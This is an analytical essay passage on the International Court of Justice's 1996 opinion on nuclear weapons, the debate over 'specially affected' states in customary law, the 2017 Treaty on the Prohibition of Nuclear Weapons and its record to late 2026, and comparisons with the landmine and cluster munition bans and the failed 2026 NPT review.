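The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists 28 states that sent written statements and 22 that spoke at hearings between 30 October and 15 November 1995. By the campaign's count, 13 of the 22 argued that using the weapons was illegal. Britain, France, Russia and the US took part, but China did not. Peace and Health Blog says Colombia, Guyana and Nauru gave in to pressure and dropped out at the last minute. The Court's record shows that Nauru asked on 20 October to withdraw written comments it had filed, but gives no reason.

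States without nuclear weapons easily found expert lawyers. The Solomon Islands brought James Crawford of Cambridge, Philippe Sands of London and two professors from Brussels, and Samoa brought professors from Geneva and New Jersey. These states could also call people who knew what the weapons did. Lijon Eknilang, from Rongelap in the Marshall Islands, described her seven miscarriages and the babies born without bones after the American tests at Bikini. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke as part of Japan's delegation. According to Peace and Health Blog, the Japanese government had told them not to use the word "illegality", and it distanced itself from their statements when they disobeyed. None of these delegations could say how a nuclear state would use its weapons.

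Georges Abi-Saab, speaking for Egypt, quoted a Swahili saying that when elephants fight, the grass suffers, and asked the judges to define the legal limits of the elephants' freedom. Australia told the Court that nuclear weapons were illegal but asked the judges not to answer the question, fearing they might find the weapons legal. Campaigners had debated the same risk at length before they began their campaign.

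### What the nuclear states argued

The *Written Statement of Government of the United States of America* (1995) first asked the judges to use their discretion and decline to answer. It called the question "vague and abstract" and essentially political, and warned that an answer might obstruct the practical work of disarmament. It also noted that more states had opposed the request or abstained than had voted for it. The judges replied that the General Assembly could decide for itself what advice it needed, and that they could not tell whether an opinion would help or harm negotiations. They voted 13 to 1 to answer.

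On the substance, the Americans started from the principle that a state may do whatever the law does not forbid. Treaties forbade chemical weapons, biological weapons and exploding bullets by name, but no treaty did the same for nuclear weapons in general. The Americans also argued that arms control treaties such as the Outer Space Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be "unnecessary" if the law already prohibited using the weapons. They said the 1963 test ban, which allowed underground tests, showed that possessing the weapons was lawful and implied that some uses were too. The exemption for underground tests had been a compromise that many governments disliked, but by 1995 the nuclear states were using it as evidence that everyone had accepted their weapons.

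States on the other side saw the same treaties as steps toward a complete ban. Weeramantry thought that accepting what one cannot prevent is very different from consenting to it.

The two sides also disagreed about what it meant when states did not object to the nuclear powers' claims. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America a nuclear-free zone, and the five nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons against its members. They attached declarations reserving exceptions, and no member of the treaty objected, which the Court mentioned twice. In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, the American judge Stephen Schwebel concluded that the Latin American states had recognized nuclear weapons as lawful in some circumstances. Weeramantry replied that several of the same states, including Costa Rica, had voted in the General Assembly for resolutions calling any use a crime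 against humanity. Schwebel's inference works only if the states' silence about the declarations outweighs those votes.

None of the nuclear states claimed that their weapons were exempt from humanitarian law, the part of international law that limits how armies may fight. Britain, Russia and the US each expressly conceded to the judges that it applied. This law forbids armies to attack civilians, use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, or cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The remaining dispute was whether any use of a nuclear weapon could satisfy these rules.

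### Non-use against deterrence

Before reaching that dispute, the judges considered whether a specific ban had become customary law. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, a belief known as *opinio juris*.

As evidence of state practice, the states that wanted a ban pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war in the fifty years since Nagasaki. They argued that this consistent restraint showed that even the nuclear states believed they had a legal duty not to use the weapons. The nuclear states denied believing this. They said they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence, and that circumstances that might have justified it had fortunately not arisen. The United States added that abstaining for "humanitarian, political or military reasons" does not create customary law.

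This put the nuclear states in a strong position, because their own account was the best evidence of why they had not used the weapons. They could also point to their policy of deterrence, under which they kept weapons ready and made it known that they might use them. The Government of Nauru replied in writing that neither Hiroshima and Nagasaki nor decades of deterrence had eroded the legal conviction that using nuclear weapons would be wrong. The judges declined to rule on deterrence. They found the world "profoundly divided" over what fifty years of non-use meant, and so could not find an opinio juris in it.

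As evidence that states believed using nuclear weapons was illegal, the states that wanted a ban cited General Assembly resolutions. The first, in 1961, called the use of nuclear weapons a violation of the UN Charter and a crime against mankind, and passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. A similar resolution in 1981 passed by 121 to 19, with 6 abstentions. Such resolutions are not binding, but the Court accepted that a series of them can show a rule emerging.

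The judges gave two reasons why this series fell short. First, several of the resolutions passed with many negative votes and abstentions. Second, the Assembly reached its conclusion in the 1961 resolution by applying general rules of war to nuclear weapons, which it would not have needed to do if a specific rule had existed. The Assembly had also asked states, year after year, to conclude a treaty prohibiting use. The Court described a "nascent" opinio juris against the weapons, but said the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" was preventing it from becoming law.

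Schwebel thought even "nascent" was too generous. He called repeating a resolution against steady opposition "a mark of ineffectuality in law formation". Two US government lawyers later read the passage to mean that state practice counted and "rhetoric" did not. Deterrence is itself partly rhetoric, since a government has to tell others that it might use the weapons, but the nuclear states had also spent vast sums building and deploying them.

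### Whose practice counts most

Schwebel's argument depended on which states objected as well as how many. He wrote that the states practicing or supporting deterrence had most of the world's military, economic and technological power and a large share of its people. Lawyers can make a similar point in more accepted terms with the doctrine of "specially affected" states.

The phrase comes from a 1969 case about the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by a line equally distant from the nearest coasts, as a 1958 convention provided. West Germany had not ratified the convention, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become custom. The Court disagreed, saying that a treaty rule could become custom in a short time only if practice was extensive and virtually uniform and included the states "whose interests are specially affected". In that case,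 being specially affected had little to do with power. Judge Manfred Lachs, who dissented, left out only the 26 countries without a coast.

In 1995 the United States applied the phrase to nuclear weapons, writing that the nuclear states were the ones "most specially affected" and that no customary law could form over their objection. Britain also included the countries that had such weapons stationed on their territory.

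International law already exempted persistent objectors from a new rule, while the rule still bound all other states. The American argument went further and would have stopped the rule from forming at all. Schwebel leaned toward the same view when he wrote that deterrence was not the practice of "a lone and secondary persistent objector" but of five major powers and their allies.

The American view has some merit. A rule against using nuclear weapons would constrain the states that have them far more than any others, and the legal scholar Hugh Thirlway has argued that these states have more to lose from it. If all of them rejected the rule, it would be hard to say that states generally followed it.

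Samoa's lawyers answered with the example of apartheid. They told the Court that South Africa surely regarded itself as the state most affected by a rule against racial discrimination, yet "the world did not wait for its acquiescence". The comparison is imperfect, because South Africa was nearly alone by the end, while the nuclear states had many allies. But it shows that having the most to lose from a rule cannot by itself give a state a veto over it.

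Weeramantry questioned whether owning nuclear weapons made a state "specially affected." He imagined a country testing a bomb in a distant colony and leaking radioactive material. If the neighbors protested, he wrote, it would be strange for that country to reply that it was the most affected because it owned the weapon. He also noted that of the dozens of wars since 1945, hardly any had taken place on the soil of a nuclear power. He concluded that when survival is at stake, every nation is specially affected, not just those without nuclear weapons. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana agreed that the test should be the consequences of using the weapon, whoever owned it.

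I think the better argument for a weapon whose radiation crosses borders is that every state is specially affected. But that includes the nuclear states, so their objections still count. They would lose their veto over a customary rule, but the rule would still need general practice to support it.

The Court never used the phrase "specially affected." Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, considers whether the judges alluded to it when they wrote about adherence to deterrence, and concludes that nobody can tell for certain.

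The International Law Commission had to be more explicit when it drew up its conclusions on custom. A 2014 draft told lawyers to have regard to the practice of specially affected states. Some members objected, and the commission moved the idea from the conclusions into the commentary, despite a protest from the US. The final commentary of 2018 describes these states as the ones particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For foreign investment, for example, they include both the countries that invest and the countries that receive the money. The commentary rules out power as the test and says that in many cases nearly all states will be equally concerned. Both sides of the nuclear weapons dispute can still use this definition, since the states that own the weapons are particularly involved but every state is concerned.

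Heller accepts the doctrine but turns it against the US, the government that has relied on it most. The US has used it to claim a privileged role for itself and other powerful states, although neither the Court nor legal scholars had systematically worked out what makes a state specially affected. Heller concludes that a coherent version would give Global South countries significant power over how custom forms. He notes that even the US Defense Department, in its 2015 manual on the law of war, allows that an occupied state might count as specially affected. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, likewise wants poorer countries to use the doctrine rather than oppose it.

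A fairer definition would not solve every problem. Heller cites scholars who point out that Western governments' practice tends to count for more, whatever the doctrine says, because it is better publicized and easier to find.

### The votes

The judges reached seven decisions:

| What the Court decided | Vote |
|---|---|
| It would answer the Assembly's question | 13–1 |
| No treaty or custom specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
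| No treaty or custom comprehensively prohibits it | 11–3 |
| Any threat or use that breaks the UN Charter's rules on force is unlawful | 14–0 |
| Any threat or use must comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| Threat or use would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, with the president's casting vote |
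| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on complete nuclear disarmament | 14–0 |

The first unanimous finding, that international law does not specifically authorize nuclear weapons, helped campaigners less than it appears to. The Assembly had asked whether the law permits these weapons, but the judges held that a weapon is illegal only if some rule prohibits it. The lack of authorization therefore did not make nuclear weapons illegal.

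The judges could tie seven to seven because one of the Court's fifteen seats was vacant. President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, who had already voted in favor, broke the tie. The seven judges who voted no had different reasons. Weeramantry, Shahabuddeen and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone thought the use of nuclear weapons was always illegal. Shigeru Oda of Japan thought the Court should not have taken the case. The other three were the American, French and British judges.

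The physicians' group IPPNW (2023) therefore counts ten judges to four in favor of general illegality, with only the three Western nuclear powers' judges dissenting from it. The count of ten is fair, but the description of the dissenters is unfair to Schwebel. He called the sentence on general illegality "imprecise" but "not unreasonable", and voted no because of the sentence after it. The Court put both sentences to a single vote, so the seven-to-seven tally does not measure support for either one.

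The duty to disarm came from Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires its members to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The judges read this as a duty to achieve a result as well as to negotiate. Weeramantry admitted that this was strictly outside the question put to the Court, but thought it a useful reminder. Schwebel also voted for it, though he doubted that it could bind states outside the treaty.

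### The missing facts

Early in their opinion, the judges rejected the objection that they would have to invent scenarios. They wrote that they would simply apply the law, without evaluating "highly complex and controversial technological, strategic and scientific information". But when they came to apply it, they said they did not have enough facts.

Britain had argued that a nuclear attack need not kill many civilians, since a low-yield weapon might be used against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. Schwebel gave the example of a nuclear depth charge used against a submarine about to fire its own nuclear missiles. If even one such use could satisfy humanitarian law, that law would not ban all use of nuclear weapons.

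The Court said it did not have a sufficient basis to decide whether this argument was right. None of the states defending "clean" use of small weapons had specified "the precise circumstances justifying such use" or shown that limited use would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. The Court also left the opposing argument undecided. The use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but the judges did not have "sufficient elements" to conclude that every possible use would break it.

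The Court was a little hard on Britain, which had at least named two kinds of target. But Britain's more important omission was that it had not shown that a war begun with strikes on those targets would stay small. Its example of warships at sea is persuasive only if the other side doesn't retaliate against a city.

The United States told the Court that the legality of any use of nuclear weapons would depend on "factors that can only be guessed at", including the weapon's characteristics and effects, the military need to destroy the target, and the danger to civilians. Nobody can know the circumstances of a future war in advance, but the US government knew the characteristics of its own weapons, and a senior Defense Department lawyer helped present its case. It was using a lack of facts as a reason for the Court not to rule, even though it held some of those facts itself.

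Besides ordinary secrecy, a government might refuse to tell a court exactly when it would use nuclear weapons because it would also be telling its enemies how far they could safely go. In January 1991, just before the Gulf War, the US secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister against using chemical or biological weapons. Baker later wrote that he had purposely left the impression that the US might reply with nuclear weapons, although President Bush had already decided against it. He credited this "calculated ambiguity" with helping to prevent a chemical attack. Schwebel described the episode at length as a case where a nuclear threat was both lawful and useful. His evidence was mixed, since the UN's chief weapons inspector in Iraq had advised caution about the Iraqi side of the story.

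The judges had the power to ask for more information. During the hearings they put questions to several delegations and received written replies, but the opinion does not record what they asked. They had also decided that it did not matter who bore the burden of proof, because the nuclear states accepted that humanitarian law limited them. But the burden did matter once the judges lacked the facts to settle the question of extreme self-defence, because leaving it open let the states that already had the weapons carry on as before. The citizens' board in Cambridge, by contrast, had put the burden on the scientists.

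### Defenders and critics

The best-known American defence of the opinion came from John McNeill, the Defense Department lawyer, who died in October 1996 before finishing it, and was completed by a navy lawyer, Ronald Neubauer. McNeill and Neubauer (1997), in *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, still thought the Court should have refused to answer, but they judged the result "not inconsistent with US and NATO nuclear doctrine or deployments". They could accept the word "generally" because the US already believed that most uses would be unlawful.

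They also defended the Court's failure to decide. Judges in a lawsuit must settle the dispute, they argued, but an advisory opinion is more like the advice of a company's lawyer, who may properly tell the client that the law is unclear. They were less happy with the phrase about a state's survival, which they found ambiguous and narrower than the American position that each use had to be judged on its own facts.

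Schwebel called it "an astounding conclusion" that the Court should have nothing to say about "the supreme issue of the threat or use of force". He wrote that if the Court could do no better, it should have declined the case. He thought the law was clear enough to allow some uses of nuclear weapons.

Weeramantry, from the opposite side, also thought existing law was clear enough to decide the question. He argued that the laws of war apply to any use of nuclear weapons, however desperate the state's position, and that no nuclear weapon can comply with them. He objected to the word "generally" because it could let a state, even in rare cases, be the sole judge of its own case.

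The opinion's most serious practical weakness is that the Court did not explain what it means for a state's survival to be at stake, or who decides whether it is. In an emergency, the government with the weapons would decide.

### What the opinion changed

Each nuclear power read the opinion as supporting its own position. According to the Arms Control Association, the US and France claimed that the Court had found some uses legal, although the Court had said only that it could not decide. Britain said that its policy of considering nuclear use only in self-defence in extreme circumstances agreed with the Court's view. No nuclear state is known to have changed its deployments because of the opinion.

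The US voted against a General Assembly resolution on the opinion. In *United States of America EOV*, the US government's explanation of its vote, an American delegate complained that the resolution was not really about the Court, but repeated earlier calls for immediate talks on eliminating nuclear weapons by a fixed date, which the US had always opposed.

The duty to negotiate has been no easier to enforce. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states for failing to carry it out. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the case against Britain, finding that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began. The judges split eight to eight, and the president again cast the deciding vote.

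Peace and Health Blog cites Russia's 2014 military doctrine as the strongest sign of the opinion's influence. The doctrine reserved the right to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". The phrase resembles the Court's wording, but that is weak evidence of influence, especially 18 years later, and Moscow may have used it as a justification as much as a limit. In November 2024 Russia loosened the condition in its nuclear deterrence policy to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

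The case still helped non-nuclear states. The nuclear powers had accepted before the court that humanitarian law governs their weapons, and all fourteen judges agreed. The judges also described the existing treaties as "foreshadowing" a general ban, which encouraged the campaign for the treaty that most non-nuclear states adopted in 2017.

### The climate opinion of 2025

McNeill and Neubauer predicted that other campaigns might copy the World Court Project. Pacific island students did so in 2019, when they began lobbying governments to ask the Court about climate change. Vanuatu, a small island state with very low emissions, backed them, and the General Assembly approved the request without a vote in March 2023. On 23 July 2025 the judges held unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and that a state that breaches those duties may have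 to make reparation.

The Court had an easier task in its later climate opinion than in 1996. Nearly every state had joined the main climate treaties, which set out duties the judges could interpret. The facts were also public. Governments, including those of the largest emitters, approve the summaries of the UN expert panel's reports on climate science, so the judges did not depend on polluters to tell them what emissions do. In 1996, some of the most important facts were in the war plans of the states whose conduct was in question.

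The Assembly's 2023 request also used the phrase "specially affected", this time for small island states. The phrase concerned remedies for harm rather than how customary law forms, but it described the countries harmed, as Weeramantry had wanted.

The climate opinion is not binding either, and its supporters soon went back to the General Assembly. According to Amnesty International's *How students from the Pacific took the fight against climate change* (2026), UN members were discussing in May 2026 a resolution from Vanuatu that would endorse the opinion and look for ways to put it into effect.

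## The nuclear ban treaty written without the nuclear powers

When the World Court gave its opinion in 1996, no treaty comprehensively banned nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted one, and none of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part. The governments that wrote the ban had grown tired of waiting for results from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the United States and the Soviet Union had largely drafted.

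### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and must let international inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

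The idea for the Non-Proliferation Treaty came from Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in 1961. But the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Geneva disarmament committee that negotiated the text. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, which left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

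Both drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico tried to move it into the binding text, much as India and Brazil had done a year earlier with the phrase about development in the space treaty. It proposed requiring the nuclear powers to negotiate specific agreements, including an end to testing and weapons production. The superpowers accepted a vaguer duty to negotiate in good faith, which the World Court later interpreted. Article VI, which contains this duty, names no agreement and sets no deadline.

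The non-nuclear states also won regular review conferences, a firmer right to civilian nuclear technology and, at Italy's urging, a 25-year term instead of a permanent treaty. They did not get a binding promise that the nuclear powers would never attack them with nuclear weapons. India refused to sign. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, giving up the chance to make its renewal depend on disarmament.

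Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes the result as a "grand bargain", in which most states forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for the five's progress on disarmament. The first half has worked well, since far fewer states have nuclear weapons than analysts in the 1960s feared, and the superpowers' draft deserves some of the credit. The other members had no means of making the five carry out the second half.

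### Changing the question

Diplomats had usually discussed nuclear weapons as a strategic problem, asking what deters an enemy and how many warheads that takes. The nuclear powers were the experts on these questions because they had the war plans and alert procedures. But doctors, relief agencies and survivors have their own evidence of what happens to people after a nuclear explosion. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, had sent a doctor to Hiroshima within weeks of the bombing.

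Non-nuclear states had tried this approach before. Reaching Critical Will's *The Security of All Peoples* (2026) reports that Asian and African governments meeting at Bandung in 1955 called for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and that delegates proposed joint scientific studies of the effects of testing. Norway revived the subject in March 2013 with a conference in Oslo. The five nuclear powers of the NPT jointly stayed away, arguing that the conference would distract from practical steps toward disarmament. Mexico held a second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 146 in Nayarit and 158 in Vienna, where the United States and Britain took part.

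The most important finding was that nobody could help the victims adequately. NPT Briefing Book's *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reprints the chairs' summaries, which word this point differently. The Norwegian chair thought it "unlikely" that any state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency, and wrote that building the capacity to do so "might not be possible". The Mexican chair called the lack of capacity "a fact" and wrote that nobody could create such capacity. The Austrian chair again used "unlikely".

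The chairs wrote these summaries on their own authority, without negotiating them with the participants. This gave the hosts the advantage the superpowers had held in Geneva. The Mexican chair used it most freely, declaring that the time had come for talks on a binding treaty. He also listed future hereditary disease among the effects of radiation, although long-running studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in such disease. The Austrian chair was more careful and recorded that some delegations still preferred a step-by-step approach to disarmament.

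Outsiders were less able to judge how likely a nuclear explosion was. The summaries from Nayarit and Vienna both describe the risk as growing because of cyberattacks, human error and weapons kept on high alert. Outsiders could study past accidents and false alarms, but only the nuclear-armed states knew their own current procedures. The Austrian chair partly avoided the problem by arguing that even a low probability was unacceptable given such severe consequences.

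The new question attracted governments that would never have joined a campaign against deterrence. In April 2013, 80 states declared in a joint statement that never using nuclear weapons again, "under any circumstances", was in the interest of humanity's survival. Denmark, Iceland, Luxembourg and Norway signed it, although they belong to NATO, whose members rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and all four now oppose the ban treaty.

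### Changing the forum

Supporters of a ban went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The obvious place to negotiate was the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the successor to the committee that had produced the NPT, but it works by consensus and had not completed a treaty since the test ban talks of 1996, which India had blocked. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations the following year.

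The United States had sent its NATO allies a paper two months earlier, urging them to vote against holding talks and to stay away if the talks went ahead. About forty states boycotted them, so the first draft came from the conference's president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. The delegates finished the text in about four weeks of meetings and adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the vote against. Its parliament had pressed the government to go. The Dutch delegation objected that the text conflicted with its NATO commitments and that the verification provisions were inadequate.

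The supporters would have had no treaty if they had needed consensus. But because the nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, the supporters had no chance to bargain with them.

### What the treaty requires

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect on 22 January 2021, after fifty states had ratified it. Its text, printed in NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), bars members from developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. Members also may not let another state station such weapons on their territory, or help or encourage anyone to do anything the treaty forbids. No state may join with reservations.

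The treaty does not contain the word "deterrence". Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a group that supports the treaty, explains that deterrence is a state of mind in an adversary, so the drafters banned the activities meant to produce it.

A state with nuclear weapons can destroy them and then join, or join first and destroy them under a plan with a deadline, which the members later set at ten years. A "competent international authority" is supposed to verify the destruction, but the treaty leaves the members to choose one later. Critics see this as a sign that the drafters lacked expertise, and few non-nuclear states do know how to confirm that a warhead is gone without learning its design. But the superpowers also left the section on inspections blank in their 1967 drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They filled it within months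 because they meant to use the treaty, while the ban's drafters had no nuclear-armed state to inspect.

The nuclear powers' absence also affects the treaty's provisions for victims. Each member must provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction harmed by nuclear use or testing, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help the affected members, and other members must help if they are able. No state that has used or tested the weapons has joined, so the main duty falls on countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other governments set off the bombs.

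### Its record by December 2026

The treaty has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a report from the UN's news service. Together they are a narrow majority of the world's states, but none of them has nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid counts 44 states as opposed, including all nine nuclear-armed states and 31 of the 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Every African state supports the treaty, while 33 of Europe's 47 states oppose it.

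The parties met in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported. They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. BASIC (2026), a British research group, had argued before the conference that carrying out the treaty's duties to victims would be a key test of its credibility.

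At their first meeting the parties also set up the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group so that they would have their own expertise. The group reported on nuclear arsenals, risks and humanitarian effects in 2023, and followed with its *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025). In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent panel of scientists on the effects of nuclear war, with Britain, France and Russia voting against. By April 2026 the panel was consulting governments and experts, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). If governments accept its findings, the nuclear powers will find it harder to dismiss the evidence as campaigning.

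For a few years the treaty seemed to be influencing investors. The campaign groups ICAN and PAX count the banks, pension funds and insurers with significant stakes in companies that make nuclear weapons. The number fell from 287 to 260 in their report of early 2025, a quarter lower than when the treaty took effect, according to Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*. It then rose by about 15 percent to 301 (Malay Mail, 2026). The 301 institutions held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds, some $195 billion more than before, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*.

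The comparison is rough because the newer report covers 25 companies instead of 24, and rising share prices probably explain part of the increase in value. But if investors had left because they thought the weapons were illegitimate, a rearmament boom should not have brought so many back. The treaty does not mention financing, though Norwegian People's Aid interprets the ban on assistance as covering controlling shareholdings and loans earmarked for nuclear weapons work. In late 2025 the European Commission approved rules that allow investments in defence companies, including nuclear weapons makers, to count as meeting environmental, social and governance standards.

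The treaty has done no better with America's allies. Some umbrella states sent observers to the first two meetings, but none of the 31 that oppose the treaty came to the third, in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017 but never signed it. It joined NATO in 2024 and now votes against the treaty at the General Assembly.

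No nuclear power is known to have changed its doctrine because of the ban. The number of warheads available for military use fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017, the year of the vote, and had risen to 9,745 by early 2026. The treaty has not stopped this rise, though Russia's war in Ukraine and the rivalry between China and the United States explain it far better than the treaty does.

The parties have generally kept to the rules, which is easy for states that never had the weapons. It has been harder for Kazakhstan, a Russian ally. Norwegian People's Aid judged that Kazakhstan breached the treaty in 2024 by letting Russia aim a test launch of an intercontinental missile at a firing range on Kazakh territory. There seems to have been no such launch in 2025, though nobody has shown that the treaty was the reason.

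### Can a rule disarm anyone who rejects it?

On the day of the vote in 2017, the United States, Britain and France said that they would never join the treaty, and that a ban that ignored the reasons for deterrence could not eliminate a single weapon. So far they have been right. They can also point out that almost all disarmament has come from possessors. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today, mainly because Washington and Moscow made agreements and retired weapons they no longer wanted.

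That argument has weakened because New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The argument is also partly circular, since the objectors' refusal made it true. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* explains that opponents also consider the treaty divisive and argue that it could undermine the NPT.

Supporters reply that they never expected the nuclear powers to sign at once. Writing for ICAN, Sanders-Zakre and Shelden (2026) argue in *One Year In* that most governments are strengthening norms against nuclear weapons and building a framework for eliminating them. On this view, the treaty sets a standard that makes possession look less legitimate, and the nuclear powers' allies feel the pressure first. The 2016 American paper gives this some support, since a government has little reason to lobby its allies against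 a text it thinks meaningless. But the paper shows only that Washington feared such an effect, and the allies have since moved the other way.

The hope that the treaty will help build customary law is even weaker. The three Western nuclear powers declared in 2017 that they would not accept it as contributing to custom. Even if a court did not give them a veto as specially affected states, it would have to find a general practice despite the opposition of 44 governments, including most of the world's military powers. The number of supporting states has not grown much either, since the treaty won only one more vote in 2017 than the General Assembly's resolution against nuclear use won in 1981. But 75 states have accepted a legal duty under the treaty, which is better evidence of belief than a vote.

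The humanitarian approach also left the nuclear powers' main argument unanswered. Showing that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe does not show that deterrence makes one more likely, and defenders of deterrence rely on fear of that catastrophe to restrain both sides. The treaty's parties later denounced "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" in their declaration of December 2026, as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports. But neither the parties nor the defenders of deterrence can prove their case from the historical record, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons.

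### Landmines and cluster munitions

Two earlier campaigns had used the same method. In 1996, talks on landmines under a UN weapons convention that worked by consensus produced only modest restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the UN, and they finished it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in 2008.

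| | Landmines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Nuclear weapons (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | About 160 | More than 110 | 75 |
| Past holders that joined | Many, including Britain, France and Germany | Many, including Britain, France and Germany | South Africa, which had already dismantled its weapons |
| Major holders outside | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | US, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All nine |
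| Withdrawals | Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Lithuania | None |

The landmine and cluster munition treaties suggest that a rule can work even if the largest possessors of a weapon don't join. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munition treaty finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. The landmine treaty also seems to have affected some states that stayed out. The United States, for example, never joined but has used almost no antipersonnel mines since 1991.

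Many of the states that wrote the landmine and cluster munition treaties owned the weapons they were banning. Dozens of armies had landmines, and retired officers helped the Red Cross argue that the mines were of limited military use, so the campaign answered the military case for mines as well as making the humanitarian case against them. Armies that gave up their mines also had other ways to defend a border. Britain gave up its cluster munitions during the Dublin talks, and the drafters let members go on fighting alongside allies that kept theirs. The nuclear ban has no such clause, and joining it would require the umbrella states to stop supporting the policy they believe protects them.

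The landmine treaty has also begun to lose members. All five states that left in 2025 and 2026 border Russia and said they needed mines to defend themselves. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024, although Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. If frightened governments take back a weapon they had agreed was of limited use, the nuclear powers seem unlikely to give up the one they value most.

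### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The latest review of the older treaty ended in New York on 22 May 2026. After four weeks, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus on a final text, making it the third review in a row to fail. That record counts against the view that the non-nuclear states should have kept working through the older treaty.

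Changes between the drafts show how the consensus rule benefited the nuclear powers. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) finds that the fourth draft had lost the first draft's language on the urgency of disarmament, its criticism of arsenal expansion, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep the weapons indefinitely. Chatham House blames the five nuclear powers, which it says also removed calls to begin disarmament negotiations and milder requests for transparency. ICAN accused them of suppressing evidence on humanitarian effects, according to Platform Times' *Review conference ends without agreement as disarmament push stalls*. The UN's account doesn't go that far, reporting that the final draft kept the references to humanitarian consequences but weakened or shortened them.

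Even the weakened text failed, mainly over a sentence saying that Iran, a non-nuclear state, could never seek nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it and objected that the drafters had dropped a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian power plant, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. The final 2026 draft mentioned the ban treaty, but none of the three failures was about it, so they give little support to the charge that the ban is wrecking the NPT.

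After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they could not neglect their side of the bargain and assume others would keep theirs. The bargain is under strain mostly among America's allies. Norwegian People's Aid finds that talk of acquiring nuclear weapons grew in 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, none of which has joined the ban.

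## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

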